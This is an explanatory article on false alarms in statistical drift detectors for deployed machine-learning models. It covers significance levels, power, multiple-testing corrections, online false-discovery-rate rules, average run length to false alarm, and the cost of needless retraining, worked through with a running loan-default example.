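# False alarms in drift detectors for deployed machine-learning models: what they cost and how alarm thresholds are set

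## What a drift detector does and what counts as a false alarm

Developers estimate a machine-learning model's accuracy on examples they held back from training, and the estimate holds only while new data come from the same source as the training data. After deployment, customers may behave differently, a sensor may wear out, or a software update may swap two units of measurement. A model that tested well can then get worse without producing any error message. A drift detector checks for such changes by comparing the data a deployed model receives with stored data from before deployment, and raises an alarm when the two seem to differ.

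Two samples from an unchanged source usually differ by chance, so a detector sometimes raises an alarm when nothing has changed. This is a false alarm, which statisticians call a type I error.

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, give the usual formal set-up. A model M maps input features x to the label y that it predicts. A stored reference sample, drawn from a distribution p, represents "no change". The deployed model receives a stream of examples, and the example at time t comes from a distribution p<sub>t</sub>. Drift means that p<sub>t</sub> no longer equals p. In the simplest version, p<sub>t</sub> equals p before an unknown change point τ and equals another distribution q from τ onwards. An alarm at time T is false if T < τ, and otherwise the detection delay is T − τ.

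A lender might use a model that reads 14 features of a loan application, such as income, age and type of employment, and estimates the probability of default. The lender has a reference sample of 30,000 past applications and runs the detector once a day on that day's 500 new ones. These sizes follow an experiment in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026), which simulated 30 days of daily checks, in batches of 50 to 500, on Adult Income, a public dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 usable rows.

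### The four steps

Most detectors share an anatomy that Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, set out as a general framework.

1. Choose a window of recent data. The lender uses one day's applications. The reference can stay fixed, as it does here, or slide along behind the stream, in which case the detector compares this month with last month.
2. Summarise the data. For a table this may mean a histogram of each feature. An image needs more work, since even a small greyscale picture contains tens of thousands of numbers, so engineers usually compress it first with another model.
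3. Compute a test statistic, a single number that grows as the two summaries move apart. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, for example, takes one numerical feature and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions: if 40% of reference applicants but 47% of today's earn under some amount, the gap there is 0.07.
4. Compare the statistic with a threshold, and raise an alarm if it is higher.

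The distance from step 3 means little without step 4, as Lu and colleagues point out, because sampling noise alone also produces a distance. The choice of window matters more than the list suggests. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) illustrates this with a stream whose mean climbs steadily. If a detector splits the recent past in the middle and compares the halves, each half mixes many intermediate distributions, and neither matches the distribution at the start or the end. The detector reports a difference between two windows, which is only a proxy for a change in the process that generates the data.

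The choice of reference rows can cause false alarms too. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for the monitoring library Alibi Detect, warns against fitting a summary, such as a compression model, on the same rows that later serve as the reference. The summary fits those rows better than it fits fresh rows from the same distribution, so the fresh rows look different. Fitting the summary on one part of the old data and using another part as the reference avoids this problem.

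### One feature, one day

Suppose 20% of the applicants in the reference sample are self-employed, and ignore the other 13 features for now. If nothing has changed and applicants arrive independently, the number of self-employed people among 500 follows a binomial distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 8.9. (With 30,000 reference rows, the lender can treat the 20% as exact.)

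One day the count is 120. The null hypothesis is that the day's applicants come from the same distribution as the reference sample. The test statistic is the distance from 100, which is 20. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, here about 0.03. This does not mean there is a 3% chance that nothing changed, because that chance also depends on how often drift happens, which the p-value doesn't take into account.

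The lender fixes a significance level α in advance, say 0.05, and raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below α. In this example, the rule sets a threshold of about 18, so a count of 120 triggers an alarm. The rule also triggers an alarm on about 5% of days when nothing has changed. Each of those alarms is a type I error, and α is the probability of one on such a day.

Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a change is real. It depends on the size of the change, the number of observations and the threshold. The lender could demand a gap of 26 before raising an alarm, and the consequences are easy to calculate:

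| Alarm when the count misses 100 by | Alarm probability, no change | Alarm probability, share rises to 22% | Alarm probability, share rises to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 5% | 21% | 78% |
| 26 or more | 0.4% | 5% | 48% |

The higher threshold cuts false alarms from one check in 20 to roughly one in 230, but it also delays detection. If the share jumps to 25% and the days are independent, the first alarm comes after an average of 1.3 daily checks with the lower threshold and 2.1 with the higher one. For the smaller jump to 22%, the average rises from about 5 checks to about 20.

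More data improves this trade-off. With a week's 3,500 applications in one window and the same 5% false-alarm rate, the power against a rise to 22% goes from 21% to about 83%, but the lender must wait a week for the window to fill. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in satellite images, where detection rates generally rose with window size but larger windows took longer to fill.

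A detector can also miss a real change, which is a type II error. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, argue that a designer should control type I errors and accept some type II errors, because with any fixed amount of data some changes are too small to detect, and those usually do less damage. Their argument is sound, but they don't say how low the type I error rate should be, and a detector could reach a rate of zero by never raising an alarm.

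### Inputs, errors and outputs

The self-employment test uses only inputs, while other detectors monitor the model's mistakes. The best known of these is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which tracks a classifier's running error rate. When the error rate has risen significantly, DDM issues a warning and starts training a replacement model. If the error rate keeps rising to a second, higher level, DDM switches to the replacement.

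Error monitoring directly measures what the lender cares about, but it needs labels. The label of a loan is whether the borrower repaid it, and the lender may wait years to find out. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that identifies skin lesions, which nobody would need if the correct diagnoses were available at once. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also treat labels from deployment as scarce and costly, and combine a few of them with many model-generated ones.

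Input monitoring needs no labels, but it cannot detect a change in the relation between x and y if the distribution of x stays the same. In a recession, for example, the same kinds of people might apply for loans as before, but more of them would default. An error-based detector does not respond to a change in the applicants that leaves the error rate the same.

One compromise is to monitor the model's own outputs. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) test whether the distribution of a classifier's confidence scores has changed. One number per prediction is much easier to test than a whole image or a row of 14 features, and the test requires no labels. They accept that it will probably miss any change that doesn't affect the model's performance.

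### One comparison or many

A batch test compares one fixed batch with the reference sample, and α applies to that one comparison. A sequential detector makes a new decision after every observation or block, with no fixed end. The lender runs a batch test each day, and the daily repetition makes the whole routine a sequential procedure. The 5% therefore applies to each day's test, not to the whole year. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, notes that classical tests designed for one fixed sample have an inflated type I error when applied repeatedly.

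Time is often a more natural measure of false alarms for a sequential detector. The run length is the time from the start of monitoring to the first alarm, and its mean when nothing changes is the average run length to false alarm (ARL). In Alibi Detect's online detectors, the user sets this mean, called the "expected run-time", instead of a significance level.

To measure false alarms in this setting, Ackerman and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then built a stream of 2,000 confidence scores in 100 batches of 20. Images of the missing digit could appear only after the 1,000th score, so any detection up to that point was a false alarm. They estimated the type I error as the share of 50 repetitions in which one occurred.

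### Independent, exchangeable, stationary

The binomial calculation assumed that applicants arrive independently. The theory of false alarms often uses three conditions of this kind, some stronger than others.

Observations are independent when knowing some of them does not help to predict the others. They are exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are the main case, but exchangeable data can be dependent. If you pick a coin at random from a bag of coins with different biases and toss it many times, early heads make later heads more likely because they suggest that the coin is biased towards heads, but every ordering of the same results is equally likely. De Finetti's theorem, which Hallberg Szabadváry cites, establishes that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure, with a random choice of distribution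 followed by independent draws from it.

A stream is stationary when its distribution does not change over time: any stretch of it has the same joint distribution as any other stretch of equal length. Every infinite exchangeable sequence is stationary. The reverse fails, and Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, use daily temperature as an example. Leave the seasons out and let the deviation from normal on day t be

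Z<sub>t</sub> = 0.8 Z<sub>t−1</sub> + noise,

where the noise is independent from day to day with a constant variance. Once the process has settled, every day has the same distribution, so the series is stationary. But it is autocorrelated, meaning that its values are correlated with their own past. Neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.8, and days ten apart a correlation of about 0.11 (0.8 to the tenth power). Shuffling the days would destroy this pattern, so the series is not exchangeable.

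A week from the middle of a hot spell looks very different from a reference sample of the whole record, so a test that assumes independent days may well raise an alarm. The alarm is false because the climate hasn't changed. If the test's null hypothesis is exchangeability, rejecting it is correct, because the days in this series aren't exchangeable. But the alarm is still false for someone who wants to know whether the distribution has drifted.

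### Three kinds of alarm

Suppose the lender's detector raises an alarm. Perhaps nothing changed and that day's 500 applicants were an unusual sample. Perhaps an advertising campaign brought in younger applicants, whom the model scores just as accurately as everyone else. Or perhaps a partner website started sending monthly incomes in the field for annual ones, so the model is now rejecting good borrowers.

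If the null hypothesis is that the distributions are equal, only the alarm with no change behind it is a type I error. The campaign causes real drift, and a detector that responds to it is working as designed. But the lender's staff, who spend an afternoon investigating and find nothing to fix, may well call that alarm false.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) counts an alarm as false if the shift behind it was benign, meaning that accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 percentage points. The paper studies large pretrained models that classify rows of a table without task-specific training. It compares 15 existing label-free detection methods on 14 datasets with real shifts, with each method set to a 5% false-positive rate on unshifted data. On a credit-default dataset, accuracy fell by 2.8 points and seven methods raised an alarm on every batch. On Adult Income, accuracy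 rose by 9.4 points and 12 methods did so. None of these false alarms is a type I error, the kind the 5% setting is meant to limit, because the distribution had changed. Recalibrating the threshold to a more exact 5% would therefore not remove them.

Which alarms count as false depends on the null hypothesis. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the hypothesis that the model's expected loss has risen by no more than a chosen tolerance. Under that hypothesis, an alarm about the advertising campaign would be a type I error. Such tests need at least some labels, though the labels can arrive later.

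In production it is often impossible to tell whether an alarm is true or false. Gower-Winter and colleagues stress that real data streams come without a record of when drift happened, so nobody can check most detections. Measured false-alarm rates therefore come mostly from experiments in which researchers control whether drift occurs. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. This sampling also made the data exchangeable, which a lender's real applications may not be.

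## What false alarms cost

Anyone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. That depends partly on how often real shifts happen, so it can't be worked out from a p-value or a 5% false-alarm rate alone.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the lender's applicants shift once in 200 days and the detector raises an alarm on the day of the shift. Each of the other 199 days has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the lender receives about ten false alarms for every real one. With a 0.5% daily chance of a false alarm, it receives about one false alarm for every real one.

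In general, if a shift begins on a fraction π of days, and the test has power w and significance level α, then

share of alarms that are real = πw / (πw + (1 − π)α).

When shifts are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how α compares with π. The table gives this share for a detector that never misses a shift (w = 1).

| Daily false-alarm rate | One shift in 50 days | One shift in 200 days | One shift in 1,000 days |
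|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.05% | 98% | 91% | 67% |

The lender doesn't know π, and neither do the people who design detectors. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a rate of one false alarm per 100 observations may look low in an experiment but be far too high in practice if every alarm forces someone to retrain the model or examine the data. They suggest that a trustworthy detector may need a rate more like one in 5,000. With 500 applications a day, the lender would get five false alarms a day at one in 100 and one every ten days at one in 5,000. If a real shift comes once in 200 days, even the lower rate produces 20 false alarms for each real shift.

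Monitoring many features produces more false alarms. If the lender tests all 14 features separately at 5%, and the features are independent, at least one test raises a false alarm on 51% of unchanged days (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>), or about 100 days with false alarms for every real shift. Singh warns that small error rates accumulate this way across features and repeated checks until people tire of the alerts, though the experiments measure the alarms, not whether people tire of them.

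### Investigations and ignored alerts

Somebody has to look into each alarm. In Cobb and Van Looveren's skin-lesion example, every detection requires a manual response, so they want operators to be able to choose the rate of false detections precisely. If an investigation takes the lender's staff an afternoon, ten false alarms per real shift take about a working week. A company with 40 such models would average two false alarms a day.

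*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest from practitioners and vendors. It found that tools largely automate observation and detection, while people still do much of the investigation and response. It also found little evidence on how well any of this works. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 evaluate it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate it in live production. Figures for the hours teams lose to false alarms are also scarce.

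People who receive too many alerts may stop responding to them, which engineers call alert fatigue. The usual evidence for it among machine-learning teams is *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), which reports interviews with 18 engineers who worked on chatbots, autonomous vehicles, finance and other applications. Alert fatigue was among their complaints. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) also reports on 18 engineers, apparently the same ones, so it doesn't count as a second study. Interviews like these can show that the problem exists, but not how many false alarms cause it.

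Ignoring alarms is reasonable when 91% of them are false, but it can cancel the advantage of a sensitive detector. When the share of self-employed applicants jumped from 20% to 25%, the lender's lower threshold raised an alarm on 78% of days and the higher one on 48%. Suppose the lower threshold produces so many false alarms that the staff investigate only one alarm in four, at random. They then have a 0.78 × 0.25 ≈ 0.2 chance per day of investigating the real shift, so they take about five days on average to do so. If they used the higher threshold and investigated every alarm, they would take about two days.

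For this jump, the lower threshold is faster only if the staff investigate more than about 62% of its alarms. For the smaller jump to 22%, where the lower threshold has 21% power and the higher one has 5%, investigating about a quarter is enough. A team that worries about small shifts therefore has more reason to tolerate false alarms, as long as it keeps investigating alarms.

### Needless retraining

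Some systems respond to an alarm by retraining the model. Retraining takes computing power, energy, work to collect and clean data, and experts' time to deploy and maintain the new model, and a new deployment usually brings higher risk (*When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, 2025). Labeling can be a large part of the expense. In an experiment in *What Changed?* (2026), a policy that always retrained used 2,000 labels on a harmless shift and changed accuracy by 0.002.

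Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, define a ratio ρ as the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of one wrong prediction. If a retrain costs the lender £5,000 and a wrong loan decision costs £50, ρ is 100. They score each policy by its number of correct predictions minus the cost of its actions. They tested the policies on eight real data streams and five more into which they injected drift or data corruption, and each label arrived 800 examples late.

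Poker Hand, one of the real streams, has about a million rows and so little drift that it served as a control. A policy that retrained every 2,700 rows did so 379 times, for no gain. At ρ = 1 it scored exactly 379 below a model that was never retrained, and at ρ = 100 the gap would be 37,900.

Another stream used electricity-price data in which the researchers flipped the labels from row 28,442 onwards. One policy retrained whenever a detector called ADWIN, which compares older and newer stretches of the model's error record, raised an alarm. It retrained 17 times before the flip. A more cautious policy retrained only if enough labels had arrived and accuracy had fallen by a set amount, and did so twice. The original data contain drift of their own, so some of the 17 retrains may have been justified, and 17 is an upper limit on the number of false ones.

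The cautious policy still scored lower than the alarm-driven policy when retraining cost little (29,868 against 31,093 at ρ = 1). It overtook the alarm-driven policy at a ρ of about 64 on average, though this ranged from 1 to 90 between runs. Above about 960, never retraining beat both. The cautious policy also tries each new model on a fifth of the traffic before deploying it fully, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alarms. But it does show how much the harm from a needless retrain depends on the cost of retraining. At ρ = 1, a policy that retrained freely had the highest average score on all 13 streams.

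### Automatic responses with a price list

A needless retrain can also replace a good model with a worse one, since the new model has usually seen less data. The trial on part of the traffic is meant to catch this. Sadeghian and colleagues tested it by adding a trial stage to the alarm-driven policy and changing nothing else. At ρ = 1 the score fell on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trial rejected many new models that would have been improvements.

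Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, give each possible response a price and let a program choose among them. The prices are assumptions and not measurements, but they make the comparison explicit:

| Response | Price in units |
|---|---|
| Request one label | 0.05 |
| Recalibrate the model's probabilities | 0.2 |
| Hand uncertain cases to a person | 0.3 |
| Adjust the model slightly on recent unlabelled data | 1.0 |
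| Return to an earlier version of the model | 1.5 |
| Retrain and deploy | 12 |

The Drift2Act system uses unlabelled data to estimate which kind of drift is under way, if any. It requests labels for a random sample of recent examples and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is at or below a limit, 20% in the experiments, the system may choose only among responses that need few resources. If the bound is higher, it hands cases to people and schedules a rollback to an earlier model or a retrain. A budget caps the total number of labels, and a waiting period after each retrain or rollback limits the damage that a burst of false alarms can do.

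On a stream of medical images from several hospitals, retraining on a schedule cost 41.5 units in total and left the error rate above the limit at 9 time steps. Raising alarms without acting on them cost 3.2 units but left the error rate above the limit at 46 steps. Drift2Act cost 24.6 units and kept the error rate within the limit at every step.

At a 5% daily false-alarm rate, the lender gets about 11 alarms per real shift, and retraining after all of them costs 132 units at these prices. Lowering the rate to 0.5% leaves about two alarms, which cost 24 units in total.

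Checking each alarm with labels before retraining can cost more than retraining. By Lamaakal and colleagues' formula for their bound, a model needs about 170 labels to pass the 20% limit with 95% confidence, even if it gets them all right. Those labels cost 8.5 units, so checking 11 alarms and retraining once costs about 105. A model with a 10% error rate needs about 850 labels, which cost 42 units. That is more than the cost of three retrains, and more than Drift2Act spent on the entire hospital stream. Label checks of this kind therefore reduce costs only for models that make few errors, whereas raising the alarm threshold requires no labels.

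### When more alarms went with higher accuracy

Researchers in stream learning, where a model keeps updating as labelled examples arrive, have often worried less about false alarms. Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, cite earlier findings that false alarms may hurt predictive performance less than late detection does. This is plausible for a small model that learns quickly, because it needs only a short period of relearning after a false alarm but keeps making outdated predictions when an alarm is late. Cobb and Van Looveren note that older detectors typically triggered this kind of cheap, simple retraining, whereas modern models can be difficult and expensive to adapt.

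Some experiments seem to support the relaxed view even more strongly. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, compared detectors on the Electricity data, which cover 45,312 half-hours. The model, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive, had to predict whether the price would rise or fall.

| Detector | Alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
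| None | – | 79.2% |
| Page–Hinkley | 6 | 82.0% |
| CUSUM | 22 | 81.7% |
| ADWIN | 65 | 83.2% |
| McDiarmid detector, strict setting | 105 | 84.6% |
| McDiarmid detector, loose setting | 256 | 85.9% |
| No detector, restart every 100 rows | 453 | 84.3% |

Like most real streams, the Electricity data have no record of drift, so nobody can tell which alarms were false. But restarting the model every 100 rows, without testing for drift, did better than several detectors, which suggests that any benefit from their alarms did not come from finding drift.

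Pesaranghader and colleagues attribute the gain to dependence between successive examples, an explanation they take from a 2017 paper by Albert Bifet on drift detection and "the illusion of progress". Electricity prices rise or fall in runs, so neighbouring rows often have the same label. A frequently restarted model learns from a short stretch in which almost every label is the same, and then predicts that label. If each label matched the one before it 85% of the time, for example, repeating the last label would be right 85% of the time without using the features. An alarm that restarts the model therefore improves accuracy on such data whether or not anything has changed.

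The same paper includes a test without this complication, a synthetic stream called LED in which successive examples don't depend on each other. The model must recognise the digit on a noisy seven-segment display. The stream has 100,000 examples and three real drifts. ADWIN raised about 475 false alarms per run, which left the model with roughly 210 examples between alarms, and accuracy was 72%. Most other detectors raised less than one false alarm per run and reached about 90%. The detector EDDM raised six false alarms and failed to report most of the drifts within 1,000 examples, yet it reached 88%. On this stream, late detection lowered accuracy by a point or two, while constant false alarms lowered it by about 17 points.

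The gain on Electricity also requires immediate labels. When Sadeghian and colleagues delayed the labels by 800 rows (almost 17 days of data), retraining every 2,700 rows beat a frozen model by only 727 points at ρ = 1, or 1.6% of the rows. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because the 2017 model kept learning between alarms.

Frequent retraining can still be worthwhile when labels are delayed. On Forest Covertype, a set of 581,012 records of forest land, the alarm-driven policy scored about 401,000 under the same delay, against 237,000 for the frozen model. With a gap that large, a few unnecessary retrains hardly matter. The lender gets its labels too late to retrain after every alarm as a precaution, so it sends each false alarm to a person instead.

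## Which false-alarm rate to control

The lender's 5% level applies to a single test, but its staff deal with the results of 14 tests a day for as long as the model runs. Several other measures describe that whole routine:

- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests, such as one day's 14.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of rejections that are false. The share counts as zero if there are no rejections.
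- The ARL is, as before, the mean time to the first false alarm.
- The probability of false alarm (PFA) is the chance of at least one false alarm within a horizon. The horizon may be finite, such as 30 days, or unlimited.

Suppose that nothing changes and the 14 features are independent. The table compares two levels for each test:

| | Each test at 5% | Each test at 0.36% (0.05/14) |
|---|---|---|
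| FWER for one day | 51% | 4.9% |
| Expected false rejections in 30 days | 21 | 1.5 |
| ARL | 2 days | 20 days |
| PFA over 30 days | almost 100% | 78% |
| PFA over an unlimited horizon | 100% | 100% |

The FDR has no row because every rejection is false when nothing has changed, which makes the FDR equal to the FWER.

The right-hand column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. The correction accounts for testing 14 features but not for repeating the tests every day, so the lender still gets a false alarm about every 20 days. Dividing by all 420 tests in the 30 days would lower the 30-day PFA to 5%, but it would use up the whole 5%, leaving none for tests from day 31 on.

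### Fourteen tests a day

The Bonferroni correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, here 14 × 0.05/14 = 5%. This is true no matter how the features depend on each other.

Two other corrections are less strict when several features have changed. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13 and so on, flagging features until a p-value exceeds its limit. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the FWER at or below 5%, and it never flags fewer features. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the FDR instead. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/14, finds the largest k that passes, and flags the k features with the smallest p-values.

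Suppose that a faulty partner website distorts several fields, and that these are the day's five smallest p-values:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| 0.0037 | 0.0036 | 0.0038 | 0.0071 |
| 0.0090 | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0107 |
| 0.0120 | 0.0036 | 0.0045 | 0.0143 |
| 0.0300 | 0.0036 | 0.0050 | 0.0179 |

Bonferroni flags one feature, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Without any correction, the lender would flag all five.

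On days without any change, Bonferroni and Holm raise an alarm in the same cases, because both first compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/14. Benjamini–Hochberg raises an alarm slightly more often, on 5.0% of these days compared with 4.9%. The choice of method therefore mainly affects the list of features that staff receive.

Real features, such as income and loan size, are correlated. Correlation changes the number of days with an alarm but not the expected number of false rejections. At 5% per test, the lender still averages 0.7 false rejections a day, or 21 in 30 days. If the features came in seven pairs of exact copies, the share of days with a false alarm would fall from 51% to 30%, but each alarm would flag an average of 2.3 features instead of 1.4. Staff might find an alarm that flags more features more convincing, although a copied feature adds no evidence.

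Correlation also makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. Its daily FWER is 2.5% with the seven pairs and 0.36% with 14 copies of one feature. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, describes the same problem when an analyst searches for a change with several summaries of the data. Bonferroni remains valid there but ignores the dependence between the searches. Repeating the whole search on resampled data that contain no change accounts for this dependence.

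The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or have some forms of positive dependence. To cover every form of dependence, the lender would have to divide the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/14 ≈ 3.25.

Tests on successive days can also depend on each other, especially if their windows overlap. Ackerman and colleagues simulated 81 tests at the 5% level on a growing sample from an unchanged distribution. At least one test raised a false alarm in 23% of the simulations, compared with the 98.4% expected if the tests were independent.

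### An endless series of tests

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but the lender must decide each day whether to raise an alarm before it sees the next day's data. Online FDR rules solve this by setting each day's significance level from the results so far. They spread an initial budget over an infinite series of days and add to it after each alarm.

One widely used rule is LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". The user picks weights g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>, … that sum to 1, for example g<sub>j</sub> = 1/(j(j + 1)). To keep the FDR at or below 5%, a common version of the rule sets

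level on day t = 0.025 g<sub>t</sub> + 0.025 g<sub>t−a₁</sub> + 0.05 (g<sub>t−a₂</sub> + g<sub>t−a₃</sub> + …),

where a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, … are the days of earlier alarms. The level is 1.25% on day 1. By day 100, without any alarms, it has fallen to 0.00025%. If the share of self-employed applicants jumps to 25% that day, the test detects it with a probability of about 3%, compared with 78% at the 5% level. An alarm on day 100 would raise the next day's level back to 1.25%.

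The level has to fall this way because, as long as nothing changes, an FDR of at most 5% means the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. The levels for all future days must therefore add up to a small number.

SAFFRON, a refinement of LORD, reduces the budget only on days when the p-value is above a cutoff such as 0.5, but then by twice that day's level. This helps if many tests concern real changes, because their p-values are usually small and don't reduce the budget. It doesn't help the lender, whose applicants shift once in 200 days. About half of the lender's p-values are above 0.5, so the double reductions on those days use up the budget as fast as LORD does.

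LORD and SAFFRON also need each p-value on an unchanged day to be valid whatever happened on earlier days. The lender compares each day's data with the same reference sample, so an unrepresentative sample would distort all the p-values in the same direction.

Rules based on e-values avoid this condition. An e-value is a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, rejecting when the score reaches 1/α gives a test with level α (Ramdas, 2026, *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*). The e-LOND rule sets the level on day t to 0.05 g<sub>t</sub>(R + 1), where R is the number of alarms before that day. A false alarm on day t makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of all alarms, so the factor R + 1 cancels. Each day therefore adds at most 0.05 g<sub>t</sub> to the expected share of alarms that are false, and these contributions total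 at most 5% under any dependence between days.

This robustness makes recovery slower. After a first alarm on day 100, e-LOND only doubles the level, to about 0.001% on day 101.

Online FDR rules suit a company that tests hundreds of models and features and regularly finds real changes, because each finding adds to the error budget for later tests. They help little with a single stream that rarely drifts, where it is better to set a minimum average time between false alarms.

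### How long until the first false alarm

Suppose that a detector has the same chance a of a false alarm at every step, provided it has not raised one before. Then the run length T has a geometric distribution:

P(T = n) = a(1 − a)<sup>n−1</sup>, with mean 1/a.

With a = 0.001, the ARL is 1,000 steps, but half of all detectors raise a false alarm by step 693, and 63% do so by step 1,000. About 9.5% raise one within the first 100 steps, while 10% have raised none after 2,300. If a company starts one such detector on each of 40 models and each detector takes one step a day, it should expect about four false alarms in the first 100 days, even if the detectors are working correctly.

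Wu (2018), in *Distribution-Free Runs-Based Control Charts*, obtains exactly this distribution by adjusting the alarm limits at every step so that the chance of an alarm, given none so far, is always a. Many detectors accumulate evidence over time, and their chance of an alarm varies from step to step. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that for detectors of this kind, including the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the run length approaches an exponential distribution, the continuous version of the geometric, as the threshold rises. When nothing has changed, the running score keeps falling back towards low values and starting again, and each of these cycles has a small and nearly independent chance of reaching the threshold.

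For such detectors, the PFA over H steps is about 1 − e<sup>−H/ARL</sup>. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies this formula to heart-attack patients. With an ARL of about 180 measurements, 28% of patients whose potassium level has not changed should have a false alarm within 60 measurements, but 39% of the survivors had an alarm in that period. With an ARL of about 1,203, the expected share was 5% and the actual share 23%. According to the study, potassium levels change in survivors too, though by less. A monitoring team can make the same comparison. If many more of its detectors raise alarms than expected from the ARL, either the data are drifting or the threshold is wrong.

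For a fixed period, a limit on the PFA is easier to interpret than an ARL. If the lender wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year of daily checks, it needs an ARL of about 7,100 days, or more than 19 years. Similarly, *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) sets thresholds by the PFA when monitoring has a known end and refers to the ARL when it does not.

### What the mean can hide

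The ARL determines the chance of early alarms only if the run length is roughly geometric. A detector with a different run-length distribution can have a long ARL and still often raise false alarms early on, a point Ramdas credits Mei with emphasising in 2008. The simplest example in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* is a detector that ignores the data and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to raise an alarm at step 1 or step 7. Its ARL is 4, but it raises a false alarm at the first step half of the time, while a detector with a geometric run length and the same ARL would do so a quarter of the time.

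The paper also gives a more realistic example. A detector monitors observations with a standard normal distribution and raises an alarm when one exceeds a limit, which is 1.28 for the first observation and 2.36 for all later ones. Its ARL is 100, but its chance of a false alarm on the first observation is 10%, compared with 1% for a detector with a constant limit and the same ARL.

This early sensitivity helps if the mean has already risen by one standard deviation when monitoring starts. The detector then raises an alarm at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% under the constant limit. If the shift comes later, the stricter limit increases the worst-case average delay from 10.8 to 11.5 steps. A team worried about faults in the launch itself may want this tradeoff, but it isn't visible from the ARL alone.

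Averages over different streams can mislead in the same way. If half of the company's 40 detectors have an ARL of 20 days and the other half an ARL of 2,000 days, the average is 1,010 days, but 52% of the detectors raise a false alarm within 100 days, not 9.5%. If even one detector never raises an alarm, the average becomes infinite.

One remedy is to limit early false alarms by requiring that the chance of a false alarm within n steps is at most n/ARL. At an ARL of 1,000, the limit for the first 100 steps is 10%, just above the 9.5% chance under a geometric run-length distribution with the same ARL.

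Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, uses an extreme case to show why limiting early alarms matters. No test on a fixed number of observations can detect the change in this case better than chance, yet a detector can have an arbitrarily long ARL and an average delay of at most two steps. If early alarms are also limited, the average delay must be at least half the ARL. A short delay reported with only an ARL is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

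The limit on early alarms cannot replace the ARL requirement either. A detector that raises its alarm at a random step between 1 and 1,000 satisfies the limit for a required ARL of 1,000, but its actual ARL is about 500.

### How much delay a longer run length costs

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out the shortest detection delay that is possible for a given ARL. His measure of delay is the average delay in the worst case, over all possible times of the change and all possible data before it. For long ARLs, the shortest possible delay is approximately

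delay ≈ ln(ARL) / I,

where I is the information per step that separates the changed distribution from the unchanged one. Statisticians call I the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

When the lender's share of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 25%, each self-employed applicant adds ln(0.25/0.20) ≈ 0.223 to the evidence for a change, and each other applicant subtracts about 0.065. After the change, the net gain averages about 0.0074 per applicant, so I ≈ 3.7 per day at 500 applications a day. For a rise to 22%, I is about 0.61 per day.

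The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL because evidence accumulates at a steady rate after a change, while chance rarely produces strong evidence. Without a change, the time a score of this kind takes to reach a level h grows roughly like e<sup>h</sup>. An ARL of 1,000 therefore requires a threshold of about ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which the score reaches about 6.9/I steps after a change.

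| ARL | Approximate delay, rise to 25% | Approximate delay, rise to 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.2 days | 7.5 days |
| 1,000 days | 1.9 days | 11.3 days |
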